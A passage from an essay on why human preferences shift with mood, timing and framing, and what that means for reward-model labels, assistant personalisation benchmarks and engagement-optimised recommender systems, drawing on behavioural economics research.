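| Traits and moods expressed in Reddit posts (Harry and Feng) | No fixed interval, but different forums | About 99% of variance within persons, including error |
| Ratings of preferences that a planned event might affect (Li and colleagues) | Two weeks | Large shifts in several ratings after 17.5% of events |
| Choices between the same two patients (Keswani and colleagues) | Minutes to two weeks | 6 to 20% of answers went against the person's usual one |
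| Interests shown by online activity (*PersonaMem-v3*) | Up to 30 days | 77% kept up, 13% faded |
| Habits in using an assistant (Hicke and Tomlinson) | Up to six months | Changes of 10% or less |

Expressed mood, everyday taste, moral judgment and habit are different things and need not be equally stable. A person can sound anxious in one forum and confident in the next, yet dislike crowds throughout, hesitate over a close moral call, and keep using an assistant for the same kinds of task. These things also change over different periods. A mood can come and go between two surveys without affecting either, while a slow change of interests won't show up in an afternoon.

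The kidney choices most closely resemble the labels that train a reward model, because both are single picks between two options. If people are about as consistent when they compare replies, they would reverse a fair number of labels if asked again, mostly for pairs that are close in quality. No study in the table measured a lasting goal, such as passing an exam, so we can't use these rates to decide how quickly a system should stop treating such a goal as current.

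### Do models adapt to a user's state?

Harry and colleagues also tested whether language models respond to the variation they had measured. They grouped the Reddit posts into six psychological profiles, including one for anxious, unsure people and one for driven, confident people. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas, with each profile and without one. On a measure of similarity in meaning, adding a profile shifted the answers by about 20%, and the size of the shift was about the same for every profile. They call the models "state-blind" and conclude that an anxious user and a confident one get essentially the same reply.

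The prompts don't quite support that conclusion. They told the model to answer *as* the person in the profile, so the experiment tested role-play. An assistant that plays an anxious student badly might still talk to one sensibly, or the reverse. Two answers can also differ even when they are equally far from a common starting point.

In the other experiment, three reward models each scored the same reply to the same question several times, with a different user profile in the prompt each time. With the anxious profile, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while those of the other two fell by about 1.1. Harry and colleagues infer that one model favours vulnerable users and the others penalise them.

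But only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, and adding a profile changes the prompt. Each reward model may have raised or lowered its scores for every reply by the same amount. A better test would score two replies, such as the student's hint and the finished function, with a rested profile and again with a tired one. If the gap between the scores stayed the same, her tiredness would have had no effect on the model's preference between the two replies.

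Harry and colleagues hold that a reply's quality should not depend on the user's state, but they also want assistants to adapt their replies to that state. These aims are hard to reconcile, because an assistant learns to adapt only if the reward for a given reply goes up for some users and down for others.

### An outdated answer among the options

In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues write the reward as $R(x, r; u_t)$, the value of reply $r$ to prompt $x$ for a user whose current preferences are $u_t$. A reward model is never given $u_t$, so it has to score the reply from the conversation history $H_t$, as $s(r \mid H_t, x)$. If the user's preferences have changed and the score still reflects the old ones, the model ranks replies by outdated preferences.

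In real conversations nobody knows $u_t$ for certain, so Li and colleagues use simulated ones. A program first sets what a simulated user prefers and when that changes, and language models then write six months of conversations to match. In one example, a restaurant owner asks for stories and gentle imagery after a breakup in September. Over the next two months her restaurant catches fire, the community rebuilds it, and she wins a national heritage award. By then the program has changed her preference from stories to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a boost of confidence. The correct reply among the five candidates offers a three-step plan. Another tells a story, which would have been right in September, and the other three use questions, quick tips or sympathy.

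The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, some about preferences that changed and some about preferences that didn't. The histories average about 4,300 turns. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, which removed more than 90% of the candidates. This filter explains why ten of the 25 models they tested scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. On a smaller sample of 200 questions, the newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5%.

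Low scores alone don't show that models favor outdated preferences. The 25 models scored low on both kinds of preference, averaging 25.1% on those that had changed and 27.9% on those that had not. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong options. Almost all of this modest excess comes from questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, where the rate was 38.2%. On questions from the other two generators, it was 25.7% and 24.6%.

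In a second, more convincing experiment, Li and colleagues cut the history for the 200 sampled questions down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. The models no longer had to find the evidence, yet GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that avoided the exact words of the new preference worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words. They could at least sometimes use the new preference when it was stated, but often didn't infer it from the event.

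Three people tried to infer the new preference from the user's profile, the old preference and what the user said about the event, choosing from five options. Their majority choice was the intended one on 86.7% of 60 questions. This suggests that most of the changes are guessable, though the task is easier than choosing among finished replies.

Memory tools didn't help. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event on 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random draw would, because users rarely mention how they like advice when they discuss a fire or a new job. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it had only the search results. The two newer models also did worse when they wrote their own notes from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any change, than when they read the conversations directly.

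Notes did better in *PersonaMem-v3*, which tests whether a model stops using a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, once it has expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it had a running summary of the user, and in 51.4% when it had a system that stores separate facts and retrieves the most relevant ones. The results may differ from HorizonBench's because a model can recognize an expired interest from dates and a lack of recent activity alone, whereas HorizonBench requires it to guess what the user wants instead.

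### What simulated users can show

With simulated users, researchers know the right answer and can change one sentence while holding everything else fixed. Such tests can show that a model misses a change that human readers can work out, but not that real people change in the same way or as predictably. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 82.5% of planned events were not followed by large shifts of the kind they counted. An assistant that heard about a fire and concluded that the owner no longer liked stories would often be wrong, and it could ask her instead.

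Li and colleagues set the chance that a life event changes a simulated user's preferences at 15%, to match their survey. But the survey asked about new experiences that people had planned for the coming fortnight, while the simulated events include fires, diagnoses and promotions. The researchers also had a language model write each preference-changing event together with the new preferences, and told it to make the event cause the change. The simulated events therefore probably point to the changes more clearly than real events do. Training a model to do well on this benchmark might make it infer too much from the life events a user mentions.

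The simulated users in HorizonBench also keep the same preferences between changes and never depart from them temporarily, such as when they are tired. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model recognises when a preference has been replaced. A model could answer every question correctly and still treat "just give me the code, I'm tired" as a permanent change. Other benchmarks test whether a current preference suits the situation at hand.

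Most simulated users vary even less from one situation to another, because a language model plays each one from a fixed written description. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the 1,667 Reddit users this way and compared the results with the real posts. Stable differences between people made up 91% of the variation in the simulated personality scores, but about 1% in the real ones. Naming the forum in the prompt lowered the simulated figure to 80%. Giving each person a different identity in each situation, such as parent or employee, lowered it to about 29%. Noise in the real scores exaggerates these gaps, but it can hardly account for all of them.

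None of the versions captured how a particular person reacts to a particular situation, and the correlation with the real person's own deviations averaged 0.03 or less. Harry and Feng prove that a fixed description, however detailed, can't predict these reactions better than chance unless the description or the choice of situations carries information about them. For the student, that information could come from a record of how she behaves both rested and tired, but not from a longer list of her traits. If developers train a reward model on choices by users with fixed descriptions, nearly everything those users want will look like a lasting preference.

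## What economists learned from choices that contradict plans

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study preferences without asking people about them. If a shopper buys A when she could have afforded B, she reveals a preference for A, and a consistent shopper won't later buy B while A is still affordable. If her purchases pass a slightly stricter version of this test, an economist can describe her as if she were following a single ranking. Reward models use much the same idea and add the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for some randomness.

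Passing the test doesn't mean that the ranking is good for her. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They see no reason to think the two differ when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But the two may differ when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect confusion about risk rather than a taste for it.

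### When a choice is a poor guide

Beshears and colleagues name five things that make a choice less trustworthy: the person accepted a default, the options were complicated, she had little experience with them, somebody was marketing them, and the costs and benefits came at different times. Almost none of these apply to the student's request for a joke, but several apply to her choice between a hint and finished code.

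Defaults can greatly affect what people choose. Four companies changed their retirement plans so that new employees were enrolled unless they opted out. Six months after hiring, 25 to 43% of employees were enrolled under the old rule and 86 to 96% under the new one. Similarly, if an assistant gives full solutions by default, a student who never objects hasn't shown that she wants them.

Complexity makes people put off a choice or avoid the harder option. In one study that Beshears and colleagues cite, every ten extra funds in a retirement plan were associated with a drop of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in participation. Someone comparing two long explanations of recursion might similarly pick the one that is quicker to read. Experience also matters, because people learn from consequences. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, though most don't want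 to pay them, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. A student who has never taken a programming exam similarly lacks experience when she judges which kind of help will get her through it. Marketing affects choices too. Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, partly because of branding. Sounding more certain than is justified can similarly make a reply more appealing.

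### Present bias

The remaining problem, timing, is the one that bears most directly on the student. The standard economic model multiplies the value of anything $t$ periods away by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is slightly below one. Under that rule, the mere passing of time never reverses a plan. The economist David Laibson popularised a version with one extra number, $\beta$, which Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write as

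$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \cdots\right).$$

Here $u_t$ is the pleasure or effort in period $t$, and $U_t$ is the value of the whole stream, judged from that period. Everything except the present is multiplied by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is one, this is the standard model, and if it is lower, the person has present bias. The hyperbolic rule from the discussion of inferring wants also produces reversals, but it discounts gradually with distance, while this "quasi-hyperbolic" rule puts all the extra discounting between now and later.

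Suppose an hour of practice costs the student 7 now and brings her 10 later, with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 1$. If the assistant proposes it on the spot, the hour is worth

$$-7 + 0.6 \times 10 = -1,$$

and she refuses. If the assistant proposes it a day ahead, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the hour is worth

$$0.6 \times (-7 + 10) = 1.8,$$

and she agrees. With a benefit of 10, the answer flips for any cost between 6 and 10. An hour that cost her 5 would be acceptable at either time, and one that cost 11 at neither. The value of $\beta$ is not far-fetched. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, reports an estimate of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.11, from American households' savings and credit card debt.

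If we treat these values as differences in Bradley-Terry scores, she picks practice 27% of the time in the moment and 86% of the time a day ahead. As with her tired and rested sessions, which option a score fitted to the pooled labels favours depends on the mix. Here the score favours practice only if more than about 39% of the labels come from the day before.

### Experiments that change the time of choosing

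Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive in a week. The options were apples and bananas, or chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. A week later the researchers came back and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier choice. They also varied the time of day, so that some people chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry.

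| State when choosing ahead | State when the snack arrived | Unhealthy choice, a week ahead | Unhealthy choice, on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Just fed | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Just fed | 44% | 82% |
| Just fed | Just fed | 26% | 70% |

Overall, about half the choices made ahead were unhealthy, compared with 83% of those made on the spot. About 70% of the people who had planned on fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about 5% of the others switched to fruit. Random changes of mind would not have been so one-sided. Hunger can't explain the whole shift either, because it also appeared in people whose hunger was the same both times. The shift was largest in the group that had just eaten on both occasions, and Laibson's lecture gives that group's figures as though they were the overall result.

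Many participants felt they ought to stick to their first choice until the researchers reminded them that they could have anything, and this reminder may have encouraged some of the switching. The same stranger was present for both choices, so a wish to impress that person by choosing fruit probably doesn't explain the switching.

The table also shows a problem with treating the earlier choice as the true one. Among people due to get their snack just after eating, 44% of those who were hungry when they chose in advance picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who weren't. So a passing state affects plans as well as actions. If the student is exhausted when she plans tomorrow's session, she may plan too little.

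Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) found a similar result with films in *Mixing virtue and vice*. People chose from 24 films, some light and some serious. By Laibson's account, 66% picked a light film for the same night, 37% picked one for the following Wednesday, and 29% picked one for the Wednesday after that. Delay may not be the only cause of this shift, because the researchers also found that people who choose several things at once mix them more. Someone who has just picked a comedy for tonight might pick *Schindler's List* for next week partly for variety.

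Outside the laboratory, the effect can be much smaller. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 4,474 customers of an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. The customers rented 101,545 films over four months and could keep up to three at a time for as long as they liked. The researchers scored each film on a scale from "want" to "should", based on American volunteers' ratings of 500 films. Customers chose films days before they arrived, then decided which to watch on the evening itself.

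When customers rented two films in a row, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the earlier one was more of a "should" and 11.3% of the time if it was more of a "want". Present bias predicts this difference, but customers reversed the order more than one time in ten even when present bias should have worked against it. The true effect may be larger, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second came, and the film scores are rough. Of the 818 customers with enough reversals to analyse separately, 55% showed the pattern, compared with about half by chance, so a company could not use these records to identify which of its customers were present-biased.

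Serious films may also need a free evening and some concentration, which would make the delay a sensible situational preference. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the extra time the same customers kept serious films shrank as they gained experience with the service. If the delay had suited them, they would have had less reason to change it.

Later work on groceries supports the basic finding. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran two home delivery programmes in which people chose food ahead of time and could change their order when it arrived. Their advance choices differed substantially from their choices at delivery. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn measured people's focus on the present with two questions that had real stakes. The answers were good predictors of what groceries those people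 bought and what they ate.

### What a reversal can mean

Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased" because "bias" implies that the immediate choice is the mistake. They describe several other possible explanations for the same reversal. A person may be tempted by immediate options but not by distant ones. She may have a patient planning self and an impulsive acting self, an idea that researchers have since applied to online platform use. She may doubt that a promised benefit will arrive, or distant stretches of time may feel shorter to her than near ones.

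These explanations have different consequences for an assistant. In a temptation model, an option can make the student worse off even if she never takes it, because resisting it is unpleasant. A "show solution" button beside every exercise would then harm her in a way that click records could not show. If she instead doubts that the exam will take place, the button is harmless and her reluctance to practise is reasonable.

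A broken plan also doesn't prove that the student's preferences changed. Someone who plans to run on Saturday and twists her ankle on Friday still has the preferences she had when she made the plan. Ericson and Laibson therefore call a person's preferences consistent if what she wants in a given state matches what she said beforehand she would want in that state. They suggest asking her directly, while making clear that the answer won't bind her. An assistant could ask the student in the morning, "If you're exhausted at ten tonight and stuck, would you want a hint or the code?" If she answers "the code" and asks for it that night, she is following her plan. If she answers "a hint" and then demands the code, she has reversed herself, and her tiredness doesn't explain the reversal because she had already allowed for it.

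People sometimes go further and pay to restrict their own later choices. In an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch that Laibson describes, one group of proofreaders could set their own deadlines, with a fine of a dollar for each day late. They earned $13, compared with $5 for people with a single deadline at the end and $20 for people given evenly spaced deadlines. Choosing their own deadlines helped, but less than having them imposed.

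A request for such a restriction is good evidence of endorsement, since the person gives something up and asks before the temptation arrives, but the lack of a request is very weak evidence either way. About half the people in the grocery study accepted an offer to lock in their earlier order, but Sadoff and colleagues found that those whose choices changed most were less likely to accept. They think that people with bigger self-control problems may be less aware of them. A student who tells her assistant "don't give me solutions, even if I beg" has shown that she wants to be held to her plan, while her more impulsive classmate may never think to ask.

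### Problems with trusting what people say

Developers who ignore choices and ask people what they want may not get reliable answers either. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none of them did.

One reason for such gaps is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. A student can say "I'd rather work it out myself" without spending the hour that working it out may take. Another reason is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A student may ask for hints because serious students are supposed to, particularly if she thinks a teacher will read the conversation.

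Beshears and colleagues still think that self-reports deserve some weight. Actions, like statements, can be for show, and it would be odd to work out someone's interests without considering her own view of them. They also point out that a statement can concern any time or situation, while a choice can be observed only where it happens. People's confidence in a choice may help too. Investors who picked low-fee index funds were more confident in their decision than those who picked expensive ones, so a developer might give a label less weight if the user says she wasn't sure.

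People may form a preference only when somebody asks, which is the most serious objection to relying on their statements and applies to their choices as well. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their two answers could not have come from a single ranking. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price and to the odds when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so imaginary stakes were not the cause.

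In preference data, a score out of ten and a choice between two replies may therefore measure different things. A student could rate a thorough explanation higher than a short answer and still pick the short answer when she sees them together. Developers who train on only one of these formats would not see the conflict.

Preferences that people construct when asked can still look consistent. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for things like a keyboard or a box of chocolates. Students with high numbers then bid far more than those with low ones. Yet nearly everyone bid more for the better of two similar products. Someone who saw only how each student's bids ranked the products would have found sensible, stable preferences, even though an irrelevant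 number had shifted all the bids.

### Which choices should count

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to judge what is better for someone whose choices depend on how or when she makes them. They use the term "ancillary conditions" for features that affect a choice without changing the options, such as the time of asking or the default. By their criterion, A is better for a person than B only if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If she picks A under some conditions and B under others, the criterion doesn't rank them.

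In the worked case, the student accepts practice a day ahead but refuses it on the spot, so the criterion ranks neither practice nor skipping as better. Practice would count as better only if its benefit exceeded 7/0.6, or about 11.7, because only then would she choose it at both times. Skipping would count as better if the benefit of practice were below 7.

The criterion can fail to give an answer for many people. In another lecture, Laibson (2010) gives typical enrolment rates for American retirement plans: 40% if employees must sign up, 50% if they only have to tick a box, 70% if the employer requires an active choice, and 90% if enrolment is automatic. Suppose that nobody who enrols under a harder procedure would drop out under an easier one. Then 40% of employees would enrol under every procedure and 10% under none. The criterion gives no answer for the other half, whose enrolment depends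 on which procedure the employer chooses.

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to narrow the gap by discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. This works for the worker who mistakenly thinks her employer's stock is safe, but not obviously for the student, who understands at ten o'clock exactly what a hint and finished code are.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the broader project this belongs to. In 2016 they argued that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what she does. Removing the distortions is supposed to uncover what she really wants. They see no evidence in psychology for such an inner agent. Suppose someone takes whichever food the cafeteria puts at the front, cake or fruit. Even with perfect information, attention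 and self-control, she may still feel more like cake in one layout and more like fruit in the other. Neither choice is an error, so correcting errors won't reveal which she prefers.

Their objection is strongest when an economist discards some choices as mistakes, because a mistake has to be a departure from something. It also casts doubt on the equation $s_t = g + m_t$, which assumed that the student has a fixed underlying preference $g$ between a hint and finished code. She may have no such preference in any given case. But she has still entered for an exam, said she wants to pass and asked for hints, and an assistant can act on those facts without assuming that they reflect a hidden ranking of every possible reply. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for a developer who hopes to recover $g$ from corrected choices than for one who keeps track of what users have said and done.

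Sadoff and colleagues handled the disagreement practically, judging their policies separately by the choices people made in advance, by their immediate choices, and by the choices that didn't conflict. Developers could judge an assistant's replies the same way. If a change to the assistant looks good by all three standards, they can make it without first deciding which standard is right. If it looks good by only one, they at least know which assumption they are relying on.

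### What to record with a preference label

A label should record when the judgment was made and when its consequences arrive, since the worked case depends on the gap between them. Two common kinds of data probably differ in this respect: a user who rates a reply during an exercise faces the effort as she chooses, while a paid annotator has no exercise to finish. If developers pool these labels without marking which is which, they may be mixing choices made in the moment with something closer to choices made in advance. The label should also record the default and whether the person picked between replies or scored them one at a time.

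Developers can then collect some judgments before the moment of temptation. They could show the student a hint and a finished function in the morning, ask which she would want that evening, and repeat the comparison in the evening. As the hungry planners in Amsterdam illustrate, it is best to ask when she is neither tired nor in a hurry. Ten judgments at each time would usually reveal a gap as wide as the one in the worked case. Detecting a gap of two percentage points, as in the film rentals, would take several thousand judgments at each time, so developers could do it only by pooling many users.

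Asking ahead may also change what people do. Read and van Leeuwen noticed that people who had planned on fruit were more likely to end up with it, which suggests that the plan influenced their choice. A student who wants to stick to her hints may welcome this influence, but it makes the evening label slightly different from what it would have been without the morning question.

The two judgments should be recorded in separate fields, because an average of −1 and 1.8 doesn't describe the student at either time. The earlier judgment shouldn't automatically take priority. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) discuss Loewenstein's argument that being too far-sighted can also be a self-control problem, as it is for workaholics and extreme savers. If the student planned in the morning to practise until 2 a.m., her later request to stop at 10 p.m. may be the better judgment, and her view after the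 exam could help show which was better.

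## How recommender systems mistake engagement for what users want

Recommender systems choose the next video, post or article to show a user based on what she did with earlier ones. The companies that run them mostly measure engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, likes and time spent watching. They apply revealed preference on a huge scale by treating more engagement as a sign that people got what they wanted.

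*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that the regret many people feel about their time online would remain even if platforms cared only about their users' welfare, so the profit motive doesn't fully explain it. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

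### Two systems and one more item

In their model, a user goes through items one at a time, and two systems share control of her. A reflective system thinks ahead, and an impulsive system reacts to whatever is in front of her. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it still wants more.
- $W$ is the outside option, the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes.
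- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants another.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive system, so that she takes the next one without considering whether to leave.

A session then has two phases. While the reflective system wants more, each item brings a net value of $\bar v - W$, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that she gets nothing from the content, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. The second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs her $W$. Adding the phases gives her expected net value $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

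$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is zero, the second terms vanish and $S = (\bar v - W)\,T$, so longer sessions mean happier users as long as the value per item stays the same and exceeds $W$. If $p$ is positive, an extra item that comes from a higher $q$ still adds $\bar v - W$, but one that comes from a higher $p$ subtracts $W$. The platform observes $T$ and can't tell from it whether $q$ or $p$ rose.

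Suppose that $W = 1$ and $\bar v = 1.5$.

| Version of the feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 14 items, but one is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. The last row represents people who quit outright. The user's reflective system decides whether she opens the app, taking into account what her impulsive system will do once she is there. When $p$ passes five sixths, she expects a net loss and stays away. If a platform kept raising $p$, engagement would rise by half and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, with the other quantities fixed, the value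 of $p$ that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

That result holds only if the user predicts her own behaviour well. Someone who underestimates $p$ would keep coming back even though her visits left her worse off, and the platform would never get the warning. The model also assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the ones that count.

### What the platform has to choose from

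A platform controls $p$, $q$ and $\bar v$ only by choosing among available videos or posts, each with its own combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations a content manifold. Whether optimizing for engagement does any harm depends on the shape of this set.

Content that is harder to put down is often also more enjoyable. In the numerical case, suppose value per item rises with $p$ as $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.4p$, while $q$ stays at 0.9. Net value rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, where sessions average 11 items. Up to that point, a platform that maximises engagement helps the user. Beyond it, sessions keep growing to nearly 19 items while net value falls to zero. Removing everything that appeals to impulse would therefore be a mistake.

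Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a platform might offer a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough. If $\bar v$ drops to 1.1 and $q$ rises to 0.95, sessions double to 20 items and the net value falls from 5 to 2, with $p$ at zero throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content, it has either a higher $p$, or a higher $q$ and a lower value per item. If no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

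They suggest several ways to find out which case applies. One is to measure how many people visit as well as how long they stay. In the numerical case, a feed with $p = 0$ attracts everyone whose outside option is worth less than 1.5, while one with $p = 0.8$ attracts only those below about 1.07. People with better things to do leave and those who remain stay longer, so average session length among active users makes the feed look successful. Another way is to suggest a break. Users who still want more will carry on, while those who were merely hooked will often leave.

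Surveys after a session can help too, but comparing long sessions with short ones is risky. With $p$ at 0.8, the formulas give an average net value of −0.3 for 10-item sessions and 8.5 for 40-item ones, because few sessions get that long unless she wanted most of the items. A company could conclude from this that long sessions are good for people, although raising $p$ had cut the overall average from 5 to 1. Comparing survey answers between versions of the feed is safer.

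A platform could also discourage long sessions directly. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a recommender that combined one module that promoted engagement with another that was rewarded when users stayed away. Compulsive use fell, but many simulated users eventually left altogether. Letting both modules learn from every interaction made moderate use more stable.

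### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for the reflective system in people's decisions to come back. They assume that a useful session makes a return more likely for a long time, while one that was only hard to put down has a brief effect. The rate at which a user opens the app at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left(a_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + b_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right).$$

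Here $\mu$ is her baseline rate, and the sum runs over her earlier visits. The impulsive pull of the visit at $t'$ triggers $a_{t'}$ further visits on average, and its usefulness triggers $b_{t'}$. The impulsive effect fades faster, so $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$. $a$ and $b$ depend on how well the items in the session match two hidden descriptions of the user, one of what appeals to her impulses and one of what is useful to her.

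A long enough record of visits provably determines both descriptions if the two effects fade at different rates, the sessions are varied, and what the platform shows the user doesn't depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet because recommenders normally learn from past visits.

So far, the method has been tested only on simulated data that obeyed the model's own assumptions. In the main simulations $\beta_1$ was 4 and $\beta_2$ was 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the impulsive effect and 37% of the useful effect remained. Ranking items by estimated usefulness achieved the highest utility possible in the set-up. Ranking by the sum of the two descriptions, as a stand-in for engagement, achieved roughly half of that once the descriptions conflicted even slightly. When the effects faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them. The test of different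 fading rates used about a million sessions from one simulated user. A real person opening an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many, so a company would have to pool data from users who seem alike.

Even with enough data, the method separates people's returns into a fast part and a slow part, and assumes that the slow part is the useful one. Habits also last, so the method could mistake them for usefulness, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction. It can also miss usefulness when a goal ends. If a tutoring assistant helps a student pass her Python exam, she may never open it again, and a system that judged usefulness by return visits would count this as a failure.

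### Ranking by what people say

A platform can ask users what they want instead of looking for better behavioural evidence. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each of a set of news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict each answer, in both cases from the person's inclination to read or save 42 other articles.

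In the main experiment, 6,488 new people were recommended an article based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or chance. The key comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms picked different articles. People offered the "actual" article were more likely to read it (52% against 40%) and enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But people who read the "ideal" article felt that it left them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

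Participants had to read the article whether or not they had chosen it, and they gave their ratings immediately afterwards. Some may have felt that they ought to value personal finance tips over a celebrity scandal, and nobody checked whether the tips helped them. Still, the two algorithms received the same inputs and differed only in the question that supplied their training labels. Developers of reward models make a similar choice of question when they write instructions for annotators.

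Ranking tweets by engagement did little better than showing recent ones at giving Twitter users what they said they wanted, and it did worse for political tweets. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They then asked the users about every tweet. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users wanted to see them very slightly more than the recent tweets overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the political ones less (−0.18).

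The researchers also built a simulated feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so they couldn't show what such a feed would look like with a platform's full supply. Their result does suggest that people can endorse one-sided content on reflection, so asking users what they want won't necessarily remove it.

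Companies have since tested survey-based ranking on live traffic. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules predicted a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and Meta added its predictions to the ranking system. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

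In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, asked viewers how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than engagement did, and better than answers about whether a video matched viewers' interests or was worth their time. In a 14-day experiment, ranking with a model that predicted these answers improved retention, engagement and content quality. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, the intention to return correlated more strongly with whether the video was worth the viewer's time (0.69) than with whether it matched her interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the order was reversed.

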